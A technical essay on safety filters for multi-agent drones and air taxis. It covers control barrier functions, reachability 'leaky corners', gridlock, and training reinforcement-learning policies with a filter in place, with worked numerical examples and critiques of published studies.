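The simplest remedy is for each agent to broadcast its proposal by radio before solving. This requires a message every cycle and fails when the link does. An agent can instead predict the proposal by running a copy of its neighbour's policy, but the proposal depends on everything the neighbour observes, including vehicles that may be out of the first agent's range. Two air taxis 2 kilometres apart, each with a 5-kilometre range, detect partly different traffic. An agent could also assume that the neighbour will hold its course.

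The Berkeley and MIT study assumes that agents cooperate for safety but does not specify how the proposals reach the other agent's filter. In its flight experiments, a single laptop ran the separate policies for all three drones, so the information was available in one place. The researchers say they did not analyse the effect of limited communication range.

In the lane, the drones keep their separation even if each filter has the wrong value for the other drone's proposal, provided that the filters update continuously. Suppose both policies propose to hold speed, but each filter assumes that the other drone will brake fully. At 3.5 metres, with a gain of 1, the braking that each filter assumes already meets the required total of 0.5, so neither drone brakes. As the margin shrinks, the required total rises above what one drone can supply, and each filter makes its own drone supply the rest.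 At the edge, the only solution is full braking by both, whatever each filter assumes. The total braking is never less than 1 − 2γB/c, so at worst a wrong assumption has the same effect as doubling the gain, which makes the drones brake later and harder.

That reassurance no longer holds if the other drone runs no filter, because 3.5 metres is too short a distance for one drone to keep the separation by itself.

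### Planning for the worst action

The non-cooperative filter in the Berkeley and MIT study removes the dependence on the neighbour's proposal. Agent 1 minimises only the change to its own action, ‖a₁ − p₁‖², subject to

min over a₂ of ∇B(s) · f(s, a₁, a₂) + γB(s) ≥ 0

Here B is V_worst − r. The condition must hold for the most harmful action agent 2 can take, so agent 1 needs no information about agent 2's proposal.

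The worst-case filter needs more distance between drones. If the other drone in the lane approaches at top speed and only the first one brakes, the margin becomes B = d − 0.5 − c². With a gain of 1 and both drones at 1 metre per second, the first drone starts braking at 6.5 metres instead of 4.5 and needs full braking at 4.5 metres instead of 2.5. The drones in the Berkeley and MIT study observe each other from 4 metres, so in this lane the worst-case filter would first observe the other drone too late. The extra distance also means that fewer vehicles fit in a busy corridor.

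### Inferring constraints from filtered actions

When a safety filter makes a robot swerve from the course its planner proposed, an observer who knows the proposed course can work out what the robot swerved to avoid. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let robots share knowledge of obstacles without sending messages.

In one example, a team of robots carries furniture, and only one robot knows about a certain obstacle. The filter changes that robot's action in the direction that increases its distance from the obstacle fastest. For a circular obstacle, this is directly away from the centre, so an observer can infer the obstacle's direction from the change. The observer can calculate the distance from the barrier condition, because a minimal correction meets it exactly. The resulting quadratic equation has one positive solution, which fixes the obstacle's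 position. The method works only when the filter is intervening and the robot can move in enough directions. If the robot is also correcting its distance from its teammates, the two corrections mix, and the observer's program has to separate them numerically.

At each time step, one robot takes its turn to act on its private knowledge, while the others use only what all the robots have already learned. To protect its teammates before they have inferred anything, that robot stays away from the obstacle by the safe radius plus the largest distance the formation allows between robots.

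In 100 simulated trials with two robots and two or three obstacles, the method found 90% of the obstacles and averaged 0.1 collisions. Replacing the barrier condition with a plain requirement to stay outside the circle lowered the discovery rate to 19% and raised the average to 5.6 collisions. The plain requirement takes effect only at the last moment, often after the teammate has hit the obstacle. A barrier condition produces early corrections that the observer can use to infer obstacles. Two four-legged robots tied together by a rope also steered around obstacles that only the rear one knew about.

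The method does not solve the cooperative filter's problem, because it needs the other agent's proposed action to recover that agent's unknown constraint. The air taxis already share a known constraint but don't know each other's proposals. Nguyen and colleagues can assume that robots know each other's proposals because the team plans its motion jointly. Air taxis with separate destinations and learned policies would need another way to get them. For encounters with other teams, Nguyen and colleagues also assume the worst case and enlarge the safe radius by the distance the other team could travel in one time step.

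### Actions held between commands

The barrier condition limits the margin's rate of change at one instant. A real controller checks it once per command and then holds the action, for a tenth of a second on the drones and one second on the air taxis, while the vehicles keep moving. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that satisfying the condition only at those moments does not guarantee safety.

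The gain determines whether this matters in the lane. Drones closing at 2 metres per second may hold that speed while the margin is at least 2/γ metres, and they use up 0.2 metres of margin every tenth of a second. With a gain of 10, the last step permitted at that speed ends exactly at the edge. With a gain of 20, it can end 0.1 metres beyond the edge, where no braking can preserve the required separation. The gain must therefore not exceed 1 divided by the interval, which is 10 per second here. If the filters may also be using wrong values for each other's proposals, the limit halves to 5 per second.

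The air taxis have much less room for error. At their top speed of 90 metres per second, two taxis flying head-on close by 180 metres between commands, about two-fifths of the required 1,500 feet. If the margin shrinks metre for metre with the distance, a gain of 1 per second lets them hold course until 180 metres of margin remain, and the next second uses up all of it. The Berkeley and MIT study describes its vehicles as holding each action until the next command, but its filter applies the continuous-time condition without an added reserve, and its list of vehicle parameters does not include the gain. Its guarantee for continuously updated actions does not automatically carry over to commands issued once per second.

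One way to close the gap is to check the predicted state at the next command instead of the current rate of change. Oh and colleagues do this by requiring the next margin to be at least a set fraction of the current one. This still leaves the time between commands unchecked. Suppose two air taxis pass each other in opposite directions at top speed, 450 metres apart at the closest point. If one command comes half a second before that point and the next half a second after it, the separation is 459 metres at both commands. The required distance is 457 metres, so the taxis violate it between the commands even though they meet it at both.

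*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a reserve to the predicted-state condition, based on how much the margin can change during one interval, and proves safety at all times. This reserve would be very large for taxis that can close 180 metres in a second. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* keeps the rate condition and tightens it by a bound on the error that builds up between commands. A larger bound forces stronger corrections, so the aim is to make the bound as small as possible. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) restricts the safe set to states that a backup controller can keep safe with held actions.

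Accepting a small, bounded violation is often more practical. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the vehicle stays within a slightly enlarged set if commands are frequent enough to keep the error from holding each action small. An engineer can then run the filter on the same table of V but require a larger separation, so that even the enlarged set meets the real requirement. For the air taxis, shortening the one-second interval would probably help more than any of these corrections.

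### Creases in the value function

The filter needs the gradient of B, but that gradient does not exist along the head-on crease in V. On one side of this crease both air taxis should turn left, and on the other both should turn right. V takes the value of the better outcome, so it has a valley with its lowest values exactly head-on.

A program that estimates the gradient from grid points on both sides of the crease averages two opposite slopes. These can cancel, so the filter computes no benefit from turning, although a turn in either direction would help. Small measurement differences can also put the two taxis' estimates on opposite sides of the crease, so that one turns left and the other right. Because the taxis face each other, both then move towards the same side and stay on a collision course. A fixed convention, such as the aviation rule that aircraft meeting head-on each turn right,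 prevents this if both filters apply it near the crease.

Creases, where B has no gradient, cause fewer problems in theory than in software. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025) replace the missing gradient with the gradients of smooth functions that touch B from above at that point, and require the barrier condition to hold for each of them. No smooth function can touch the bottom of a sharp valley from above, so a head-on crease satisfies the condition automatically. They prove that the continuous functions satisfying this weaker condition are exactly those that guarantee a safe set and a limit on how fast the system approaches its edge. For a constant gain, some sequence of actions keeps B(t) above θ·B(0)·e^(−γt), where θ can be any fraction below 1.

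This theorem guarantees that safe actions exist, but not that a particular filter finds them. Hirsch and colleagues give a small example in which a point on a line can move only left or right at full speed. Safe actions exist, but no rule that depends smoothly enough on the position can produce them. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a quadratic program that combines a barrier condition with a control objective produces actions that vary smoothly enough for the resulting motion to be well defined.

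A jump in V is a more serious problem than a crease, because the theorem covers only continuous functions. According to the Berkeley and MIT study, V can jump for certain kinds of dynamics unless the computation discounts the future.

### States outside the safe set

A pair can start outside the safe set, or end up there because of a gust or a held action. Measurement error can have the same effect, since the filter computes B from the measured state. In the lane, measuring a closing speed of 2.1 metres per second as 2 makes the margin look 0.2 metres larger than it is. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a term to the barrier condition to protect against such errors, without requiring knowledge of how large they are.

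Outside the safe set B is negative, so the barrier condition requires the margin to grow. Drones 2.3 metres apart and closing at 2 metres per second have B = −0.2. With a gain of 1, they would need 1.1 metres per second squared of total braking but have only 1, so the quadratic program has no solution. The required braking increases with the gain and exceeds 1 for any positive gain. The same problem arises beyond this example because V already assumes the best possible actions, so nothing the agents do can raise it while the closest approach is still ahead.

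The built-in version of the function from Choi, Lee and colleagues avoids the software failure because its program has a solution wherever the gradient exists, even outside the safe set, but it cannot restore the lost separation. With plain V − r, the program needs a separate rule for this case, and the sensible one is to apply the avoiding manoeuvre at full strength. In the example, when both drones brake fully, they still come within 0.3 metres of each other, which violates the half-metre requirement but is the best result still available.

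Simulated drones in the Berkeley and MIT study started some episodes in such states because the training scenario placed them at random. In the study's comparison of training methods, the filtered drones came too close to each other only in those episodes.

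## Handling three or more agents whose constraints conflict

A filter for two agents assumes that each is free to move away from the other. When a third agent is nearby, the move that avoids one neighbour may lead into another. A *leaky corner* is a state that is safe for every pair of agents considered separately but not for all the agents together.

### Three drones in one lane

Adding a third drone to the narrow lane example can illustrate this. Drone B hovers in the middle while A approaches from the left and C from the right, each 1.3 metres from B and flying at 1 metre per second. As before, no drone can accelerate or brake at more than 0.5 metres per second squared, they must stay at least half a metre apart, and they cannot pass each other.

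| Pair | Gap | Closing speed | Largest minimum separation the pair can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.3 m | 1 m/s | 0.8 m |
| B and C | 1.3 m | 1 m/s | 0.8 m |
| A and C | 2.6 m | 2 m/s | 0.6 m |

Every pair is inside its pairwise safe set, yet a near collision is certain. A and C each need 1 metre to stop, which leaves 0.6 metres between them, but B needs half a metre on each side, or 1 metre in all. Even if A and C brake fully from the start, they are less than 1 metre apart after 1.1 seconds, and B is then too close to at least one of them wherever it goes.

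The value for A and B is computed with B accelerating to the right, and the value for B and C is computed with B accelerating to the left, but B cannot do both. The value for A and C does not account for B.

If B's neighbours are equally far away, A and C are safe as a pair at 1.25 metres or more, but the three drones are safe together only at 1.5 metres or more. The leaky corner therefore covers distances from 1.25 metres to just under 1.5. In open air the drones could also dodge sideways, so a trap there would require a different arrangement or more neighbours.

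A filter that enforced the barrier conditions for all pairs at once would not reliably detect the trap. With a gain of 1 per second, A and B must together brake by at least 0.7 metres per second squared. A can supply only 0.5, so B must accelerate to the right by at least 0.2. The condition for B and C requires B to accelerate to the left by the same amount, so the program has no solution. With a gain of 2, each of these pairs needs only 0.4, which A and C can supply without B. The program then has a solution, although the near collision is already unavoidable.

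### Three air taxis

Choi and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulation with three air taxis. Taxi 1 flies east at 110 knots. Taxi 2 starts 1.3 kilometres ahead and 300 metres to the left, also at 110 knots, and flies diagonally towards taxi 1's path. Taxi 3 starts 1.3 kilometres ahead and 600 metres to the right, flying west at 60 knots.

Taxis 1 and 2 start near the edge of their pairwise safe set, and when only those two are present, their filters bring both safely to their goals. With taxi 3 added, every pair still starts inside its safe set, but the separation falls below the required minimum even though all three taxis try to avoid each other. Taxi 2 has the hardest task because, if all three held their course, it would pass within about 50 metres of taxi 3 and 390 metres of taxi 1.

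The simulation shows that the pairwise filters fail from this starting state. A leaky corner is a state from which every joint manoeuvre would fail, and the simulation does not prove that this is one. In the study's figure caption, taxi 1 starts in a leaky corner, but in the main text it only "may already be outside the true safe set".

Whether the taxis can escape depends on the required separation. The study considers values from 500 to 2,200 feet and uses 1,500 feet in its traffic simulations, but it does not specify which value applies in this example. At 1,500 feet (457 metres), the taxis could escape. If taxi 2 turned left as hard as possible until it was flying east, while taxi 1 held its course and taxi 3 accelerated straight ahead, all three would stay more than 500 metres apart. At 2,200 feet (671 metres), this manoeuvre would not be enough, and the taxis may well be trapped.

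### Finding and removing the corners

Leaky corners come from splitting a large computation into smaller ones. In *Scalable Calculation of Reach Sets and Tubes for Nonlinear Systems*, Mitchell (2011) splits problems in which the position coordinates depend on speed and heading but nothing depends on position. His method took 3.1 seconds for a four-variable chase, and he estimated that the full computation would take about 30 hours.

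However, the smaller computations choose their controls independently. This can only exaggerate the danger when the controls belong to a pursuer trying to cause a collision, because the pursuer gets to use several controls at once. But it understates the danger when they belong to a vehicle trying to escape, such as drone B, which gets one escape from A and a different one from C.

Mitchell suggests using the same control in all the smaller computations. The result has no leaky corners, but it may reject safe states. In the lane, for example, B could commit to hovering. Each neighbour would then have to be at least 1.5 metres away, which is exactly right when both are equally far away. But this rule would also reject the state where A is 1.1 metres away and C is 2.2, even though B can avoid both by moving half a metre to the right.

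Lee, Chen and Tomlin (2019) also worked on the problem in *Removing Leaking Corners to Reduce Dimensionality in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*. Six years later, Choi and colleagues still described the problem as open because nobody knew how to identify leaking corners without redoing the reachability analysis with all the constraints included.

A more recent method redoes only part of it. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) defines a leaking corner as any state where the combined value differs from the true one. This definition is broader than the one used so far because it includes states that may still be safe. For a vehicle with several things to avoid, the combined value is the smallest of the separate values.

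Their test flags a state if two separate values at that state differ by less than the amount the second would change if the vehicle used the control that is best for the first. If one conflict is much less urgent than the other, the vehicle can devote its control to the urgent one and still have margin left. In the lane trap, B's two conflicts are equally urgent, which is the worst case.

The program then recalculates the flagged states using the full set of variables. Wherever a value changes, it also recalculates the neighbouring grid points, and it continues outward until the values stop changing. It does this because the test can miss states. In a two-variable example, 1,344 grid points had wrong values after ten time steps, but the test flagged only 1,001. Recalculating the neighbours corrected the rest, and the whole calculation took half as long as solving the full problem directly.

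He and colleagues also tried a six-variable model of a quadrotor, with 21 grid points per variable. The method corrected 3.9 million wrong values, but took about 50 seconds to cover 0.02 seconds of motion. Running the correction step in parallel could speed it up, but it would still need the full grid, which is the larger obstacle for air taxis. Three taxis have nine variables, and even at 21 points per variable their grid would contain nearly 800 billion points.

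It can also help to know in advance which combinations of sets might have leaking corners. Jiang, Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) use reachability analysis for tasks with several logical requirements and combine the resulting sets in a tree. They determine whether the whole tree could have leaking corners by checking whether each set is an overestimate or an underestimate.

### Allowing only one close neighbour

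Choi and colleagues do not compute the leaky corners. They look for a simpler condition that keeps an agent out of them, which they call Proposition 1. It uses both the cooperative value V and the worst-case value V_worst. With a required separation r, agent i must meet two conditions:

- V ≥ r for every neighbour.
- V_worst < r for at most one neighbour.

Proposition 1 states that agent i and its neighbours then have actions that keep agent i at the required distance from every neighbour for ever.

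In the proof, the one neighbour allowed to have V_worst < r becomes agent i's partner. Because V ≥ r for this pair, the two can cooperate to stay apart. Every other neighbour has V_worst ≥ r and, according to the proof, can therefore keep clear of agent i whatever agent i does. This means agent i only has to coordinate with its partner.

This last step does not follow from the study's definition of V_worst, in which agent i is the one trying to escape. The proof requires that the neighbour can escape from agent i, which can take much more room. In the lane, a hovering drone can escape from one approaching at 1 metre per second if they are at least 1.5 metres apart. If the approaching drone must escape instead, it needs 3.5 metres, because it has to stop and then reverse while the hovering drone accelerates towards it.

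The difference is large enough to make the proposition false as printed. Suppose A is 1.1 metres from B and C is 1.6 metres from B, with the same speeds as before. Both cooperative values are above half a metre. In the worst case, B could escape from C but not from A, so only one neighbour fails the worst-case test and B meets both conditions. Yet A and C end up at most 0.7 metres apart, and B needs 1.0 metre between them. Reversing the roles in the second condition fixes this error. C would need 3.5 metres to escape from B, so C also fails the test and the condition correctly rules out this state.

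Even with this correction, the proposition protects only agent i. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this in Remark 3 and warn that the neighbours' manoeuvres may interfere with each other. The proof assumes that a neighbour can use all its available braking and turning to keep clear of agent i, but the neighbour may need a different manoeuvre to avoid another agent.

Even if the rule limits every agent to one close neighbour, agents can still conflict. The close agents form separate pairs, and the two agents in a pair must avoid each other, so neither is free to keep clear of the other pairs. Ruling out interference between pairs would require checking a number of combinations that grows rapidly with team size. The study instead relies on the learned policy to reduce these conflicts.

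### The potential conflict range

Checking two value functions for every neighbour takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues replace the worst-case test with a distance. The *potential conflict range* is the smallest distance beyond which V_worst ≥ r in every relative state. An agent farther away than this cannot force a near collision. If the vehicles are identical, this holds whichever one has to escape, so the range also avoids the problem with the proof.

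The required separation and the conflict range divide the space around an agent into three zones. Within the required separation, a near collision is already happening. Between the required separation and the conflict range, the agent can manage one neighbour but may not be able to manage two. Beyond the conflict range, other agents pose little danger. According to the project's poster, also by Choi and colleagues, when more than two agents are in the middle zone, the safety of all of them is no longer guaranteed. During training, a penalty discourages the policy from letting several neighbours into this zone. An agent also has to observe others before they enter the middle zone, so its observation range must be larger than its conflict range.

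The study's conflict range for the drones is 1.0 metre, but avoiding a head-on collision in the lane can take much more distance. If both drones start at speed v, in metres per second, and only one tries to avoid the collision, it needs 0.5 + 4v metres. That is 2.5 metres at the cruising speed of 0.5 metres per second and 4.5 metres at the top speed of 1 metre per second. Dodging sideways would not help, because an opponent with the same limits could copy every sideways move. These distances are hand calculations from the published speed and acceleration limits, not results from the study.

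The study reports computing the range from the worst-case definition but does not give the assumed speeds. Cooperative braking from cruising speed would explain the published figure, because two drones that approach each other at 0.5 metres per second need exactly 1.0 metre if both brake.

The air taxi figure fits the same explanation. The study lists a range of 4,600 feet for a required separation of 2,200 feet. Two taxis approaching head-on at 110 knots stay 2,200 feet apart if both start their hardest right turn when they are almost exactly 4,600 feet apart. At their top speed of 90 metres per second, they could not keep that separation if they started turning at 4,600 feet, even if both cooperated. The two matches suggest how the ranges may have arisen but do not prove it, and the study may have used unstated assumptions.

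The difference matters more for the proof than for training. With a shorter range, the penalty for crowding starts later, but the policy can still learn from it. The proof needs a range that covers the worst case. In the lane trap, B's neighbours are 1.3 metres away, so no drone has a neighbour within 1.0 metre and the condition does not rule out the trap. A range of 4.5 metres would rule it out, but the drones can observe each other only within 4 metres.

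The three-taxi example also illustrates Remark 3, if its required separation is 2,200 feet. Taxi 1 starts 1.33 kilometres from taxi 2 and 1.43 kilometres from taxi 3. Only taxi 2 is within the published range of 4,600 feet (1.40 kilometres), so taxi 1 has one neighbour within range and meets the condition. Taxi 2 has two, because taxi 3 is 900 metres away.

### Choosing which neighbour to avoid

When an agent has several close neighbours, its filter handles only the most urgent one, meaning the neighbour with the smallest margin, V − r. Choi and colleagues call two agents a *potential collision pair* if each is the other's most urgent neighbour. Handling one neighbour at a time helps because a single barrier condition always has a solution inside the pairwise safe set, whereas several together may have none.

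A drone's filter may choose to handle a neighbour whose own filter is handling a different drone. Suppose A is now 1.8 metres to the left of B and C is 1.6 metres to B's right, with B hovering and the other two approaching at 1 metre per second. The margins are 0.8 metres for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0.9 for A and C. A's filter therefore handles B, while the filters of B and C handle each other. The three drones are not trapped yet, because if A and C brake fully, they stop 0.8 and 0.6 metres from B.

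The filters brake less hard than that. With a gain of 1 and policies that propose to hold speed, C must decelerate at 0.4 metres per second squared relative to B. C brakes at 0.2 and B accelerates at 0.2, which takes B towards A.

Meanwhile, A's filter calculates that A and B need 0.2 in total. It makes A brake at 0.1 and relies on B to accelerate away at 0.1. But B is accelerating towards A, so their margin shrinks at 1.1 metres per second, faster than the 0.8 that the barrier condition allows.

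When commands update every tenth of a second, A becomes B's most urgent neighbour after 0.4 seconds, and B's filter switches to avoiding A. The switch comes too late, because A and C are by then 2.63 metres apart and need 1.69 metres to stop, which leaves 0.94 metres where B needs 1.0. The drones have entered a leaky corner, even though the smallest margin between any pair is still nearly 0.4 metres. B's filter then switches back and forth between its neighbours, and its corrections largely cancel out.

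Enforcing the conditions for all three pairs would have made A and C brake harder from the start. The condition for A and C alone requires 0.55 metres per second squared in total, but they applied only 0.3. However, the combined program can have no solution, as in the lane trap with a gain of 1.

Choosing the smallest margin can also give odd priorities. In the original trap, with both neighbours 1.3 metres from B, A's margin is 0.3 metres with B but only 0.1 metres with C. A's filter therefore handles C, although A would have to pass through B to reach C. This happens because each margin depends only on the two agents in the pair and does not account for an agent between them.

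The Berkeley and MIT study does not report how often its agents' choices are not mutual. Its policy is trained to avoid crowds, which should make such choices rarer but cannot rule them out.

### Gridlock

Conflicting constraints can also cause *gridlock*, in which the filters keep the agents safely apart but no agent can make progress towards its goal.

Suppose three drones are on course to cross the same point from three evenly spaced directions, and their policies keep commanding straight flight. The filters slow the drones until they hover in a triangle, perhaps 0.6 metres apart. Each drone's route runs between the other two, but it needs a gap of at least 1 metre to pass. No drone can proceed until another moves aside, and none of the policies commands that.

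The drones could solve this by circling the centre in the same direction. Their distances from each other would not change, so the manoeuvre would be safe. At 0.4 metres per second, which their acceleration limit allows, half a turn would take about three seconds and bring each drone to the side it was trying to reach.

The filter would allow this manoeuvre but would not produce it, because it changes the current proposals as little as possible. If all the proposals point straight at the centre, its corrections mostly slow the drones down. Something else has to break the symmetry, such as a traffic rule that everyone keeps to the right. In the Berkeley and MIT study, the task policy has this role. It observes the goals of nearby agents, so it can learn to go around them or wait before a gridlock forms.

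Gridlock shows up in travel times and missed waypoints but not in collision counts, because drones can be stuck without colliding. In the flight experiment with three Crazyflies, the policy trained with the filter completed the course in 12.95 seconds. The policy trained without it took 25.29 seconds, because one drone had to make a second attempt at a waypoint. This was a temporary blockage rather than full gridlock.

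Air taxis cannot wait by hovering, so a taxi that cannot reach its waypoint has to fly past and come round again. The study's reward for air taxis encourages the policy to learn this full turn. At cruising speed and the maximum turn rate, a full circle takes 63 seconds, covers 3.6 kilometres and is more than a kilometre wide, so a taxi that circles to avoid one conflict may cause another.

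## Training the policy with the filter in place

The task policy has to learn when to yield and how to avoid crowds, and what it learns depends on when the filter starts correcting its actions.

The simplest approach is to train the policy without the filter and add it only for flight. The learner can try any action during training, but its rewards come from actions that the filter will later change. The Crazyflie that needed a second attempt at its waypoint was flying a policy trained this way.

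The filter can instead run from the first training step. The policy then learns from the actions the agents actually carry out, and the filter prevents collisions during training, which matters if the agents train on real hardware. But an untrained policy proposes nearly random actions, and the filter corrects many of them, so the agents explore less.

Choi and colleagues phase the filter in halfway through training to get some of the benefits of training with and without it. They can do this because they train in a simulator.

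### The study's recipe

Their policy is a *graph neural network*, which treats agents as points and links those within observation range of each other. The network processes each neighbour's relative position, speed and goal with the same weights and combines the results, so it works with any number of neighbours. The researchers train it with four agents and test it with more. They took the design from InforMARL, a method for multi-agent navigation, and extended it from single goals to sequences of waypoints, each with a position, heading and speed.

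The researchers place the agents and waypoints at random in every training episode. For the drones, they surround each waypoint with a field of reference velocities shaped like the magnetic field around a coil. A drone that follows the field passes through the waypoint in the right direction, even if it starts on the wrong side. The reward depends on the mismatch between the drone's velocity and the reference. As printed, the formula gives a higher reward for a larger mismatch, so it is presumably missing a minus sign. For the air taxis, the reward uses the shortest time a taxi would need to reach the waypoint, given its limits on turning and acceleration.

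The first half of training has no filter and no safety penalty, so the policy only learns to navigate. The filter then switches on, and the required separation grows from zero to its full value, half a metre for the drones. The conflict range grows with it. A training schedule that gets harder in stages is called a *curriculum*.

The growing separation makes the change only somewhat less abrupt. When two drones approach each other in the narrow lane at half a metre per second each, a filter with a gain of 1 per second starts to brake them at 1.5 metres if the required separation is zero and at 2 metres if it is half a metre. With this gain, most of the distance is for braking and doesn't depend on the required separation, so the larger change for the policy comes when the filter switches on.

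### A penalty for crowding

In the second half of training, the policy also loses reward for flying into crowds. Let d_j be an agent's distance to neighbour j, c_j the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and R the potential conflict range. The *conflict penalty* is

C = the sum of max(0, R − d_j) · max(0, d_j · c_j) over all neighbours with d_j < R

A neighbour adds to the penalty only if it is inside the range and approaching. The penalty applies only when more than one neighbour is inside the range, whether or not they are all approaching.

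For the drones, R is 1 metre. Suppose drone A is 0.8 metres from drone B and closing at 0.5 metres per second, while drone C is 0.6 metres from B and closing at 0.4 metres per second. A adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to B's penalty and C adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096, so B loses 0.176 of reward at that step. If C were flying away, it would add nothing, but B would still lose the 0.08 from A. If C were more than a metre away, B would lose nothing, even with A at the same distance and speed.

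The study labels the last factor "relative distance change", but in the printed formula it is the closing speed multiplied by the distance. For a given closing speed, the penalty therefore peaks at half the conflict range and shrinks at closer range. For the drones, the peak is at half a metre, which is the required separation, so the penalty starts to shrink only when the agents are already in a near collision.

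Three drones within a metre of each other lose reward as they converge, even if every pair is still safe. Two drones flying straight at each other lose no reward, however close they get, as long as no third drone is in range, because the filter can handle a pair. A direct penalty for near collisions would also teach the policy little at this stage, because near collisions are so rare with the filter running that the penalty would almost always be zero.

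### Nine ways to train the same policy

To find out which parts of the training method matter, Choi and colleagues trained nine variants of the drone policy for the same number of steps. They tested all nine with the filter on, so the comparison measures how well each policy works with the filter, not how often it would collide without it. Each variant flew 100 random episodes, 25 for each of four random seeds.

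The table shows results for six agents that must all pass through the same two waypoints before heading for separate goals. A potential conflict is a moment when an agent has several neighbours within its conflict range.

| Filter during training | What the penalty targets | Travel time | Waypoints reached (of 3) | Potential conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 29.18 s | 2.11 | 21.9% |
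| None | Near collisions | 29.77 s | 2.06 | 19.7% |
| None | Crowding | 28.59 s | 2.26 | 19.7% |
| From the start | Nothing | 29.11 s | 2.20 | 17.1% |
| Phased in | Nothing | 28.46 s | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Phased in | Near collisions | 28.92 s | 2.27 | 17.0% |
| Phased in | Leaving the pairwise safe set | 28.98 s | 2.32 | 15.8% |
| Phased in | Filter corrections | 31.25 s | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Phased in | Crowding (the full method) | 28.59 s | 2.42 | 15.1% |

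The policy trained with the filter does better than the one trained without it in 23 of 27 comparisons, ties in two and does slightly worse in two, so the study's claim that training with the filter is better "across all metrics" is nearly right. The comparisons cover three metrics in three test scenarios for each of the three penalty settings that appear both with and without the filter: no penalty, the near-collision penalty and the crowding penalty.

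The exceptions all concern travel time or waypoints. In the four-agent scenario, for example, the policy trained with the filter and the crowding penalty takes 17.81 seconds, compared with 17.73 without the filter. In the six-agent scenario, both policies take 28.59 seconds. Potential conflicts fall in all nine comparisons.

These comparisons also mix the effect of the filter with the effect of phasing it in. The variant with the filter from the start helps to separate them. With six agents, running the filter from the start cuts potential conflicts from 21.9% to 17.1%, and phasing it in lowers them only slightly further, to 16.9%. Phasing it in matters more for reaching waypoints, especially in a simulation of the three-drone flight. There, the policy trained without the filter reached 2.14 of 3 waypoints, the one with the filter from the start reached 2.17, and the one with the filter phased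 in reached 2.78.

The evidence for the crowding penalty is weaker. Of the four penalties tested alongside the filter, it gives the shortest travel time and the most waypoints reached in every scenario. Compared with no penalty, it lengthens travel time slightly in all three scenarios. With six agents, it lowers potential conflicts from 16.9% to 15.1% and raises waypoints reached from 2.33 to 2.42, but with three drones it lowers waypoints reached from 2.78 to 2.71. The waypoint differences are smaller than the reported spreads of about 0.2. The study describes its seeds as evaluation seeds and does not report retraining any variant, so another training run could change how the variants rank.

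Penalising filter corrections has a much larger effect. It cuts potential conflicts to 6.9%, but the agents reach only 1.74 waypoints. Since crowds form at the shared waypoints, the policy probably avoids crowds by staying away from its goals. The cooperative filter may contribute because it moves both agents in a pair. A hovering drone still receives a correction, and loses reward, when a neighbour flies at it.

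### Proposals that the learner cannot tell apart

Researchers penalise corrections because the filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action. These proposals all earn the same reward, so the learner cannot distinguish them by reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this problem *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

In the earlier example of two drones 3.5 metres apart in the lane, the filter makes each drone brake at 0.25 metres per second squared whether both policies propose 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The learner therefore gets no signal that proposing 0.2 was better than proposing 0 or 0.1.

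In open air, the filter removes only part of the information in a proposed action. If a drone has to do all the avoiding itself, forbidden proposals remain distinguishable when the filter moves them to different points on the edge of the allowed set, but become identical when they differ only in how far they lie beyond that edge.

The cooperative filter can even reinforce the wrong change, because a drone that proposes less braking than its neighbour also brakes less. If braking reduces reward, each drone gains by proposing a little less. Both drones use the same policy, so their proposals fall together and each drone's executed braking stays at 0.25. The policy could drift far this way without changing what the drones do.

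A policy that has drifted depends on its filter. This may partly explain why the policy that Gadipudi and colleagues trained with a filter collided so often once they removed the filter.

The harm from aliasing depends on where the training software puts the filter. Many learning algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the future reward for each proposal, and then adjust the policy towards proposals with high predicted rewards. If the software treats the filter as part of the environment, the critic has to learn from experience that aliased proposals lead to the same future reward. This arrangement works with any standard learning algorithm. The Berkeley and MIT researchers use it by building the filter into their simulated environment.

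The alternative is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The software then calculates how a small change in the proposal affects the executed action. If the filter cancels the change, the effect is exactly zero, so that part of the proposal receives no training signal. This arrangement also takes more computation. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable reward is the same for both arrangements. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm with the filter inside the policy, but with suitable remedies this arrangement matched or beat the other across a range of environments.

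When the filter is part of the environment, a penalty proportional to the correction is commonly subtracted from the reward. In the lane, proposals of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 need corrections of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, so their rewards differ again. Markgraf and colleagues report that agents trained this way often outperform agents trained with a constant penalty or none, and that experiments on real quadrotors confirmed this.

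When the filter is inside the policy, researchers usually add a term to the training objective that grows with either the amount by which the proposed action violates the constraint or its distance from the safe action. Another approach updates the policy twice, once for the unsafe proposed action, with a penalty, and once for the corrected action.

The Berkeley and MIT ablation is a reason not to apply the common remedy, a correction penalty, unchanged to several agents. The researchers say they tuned each penalty's weight carefully, yet agents trained with the correction penalty still reached many fewer waypoints. Their own crowding penalty does not address aliasing. It depends only on the agents' positions and motion, so proposals that lead to the same motion receive the same penalty.

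### When a filter costs nothing in the end

Aliasing can slow learning without lowering the best result that learning could reach. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter has no long-run cost for a single agent under these conditions:

- The filter always keeps the system inside its largest safe set, and never changes an action that would have kept it there anyway.
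- Every training episode starts inside that set.
- The dynamics, the rewards and the filter stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter runs after training.

If a policy earns close to the best possible reward with the filter in place, that reward is also close to the best that any perfectly safe policy could earn.

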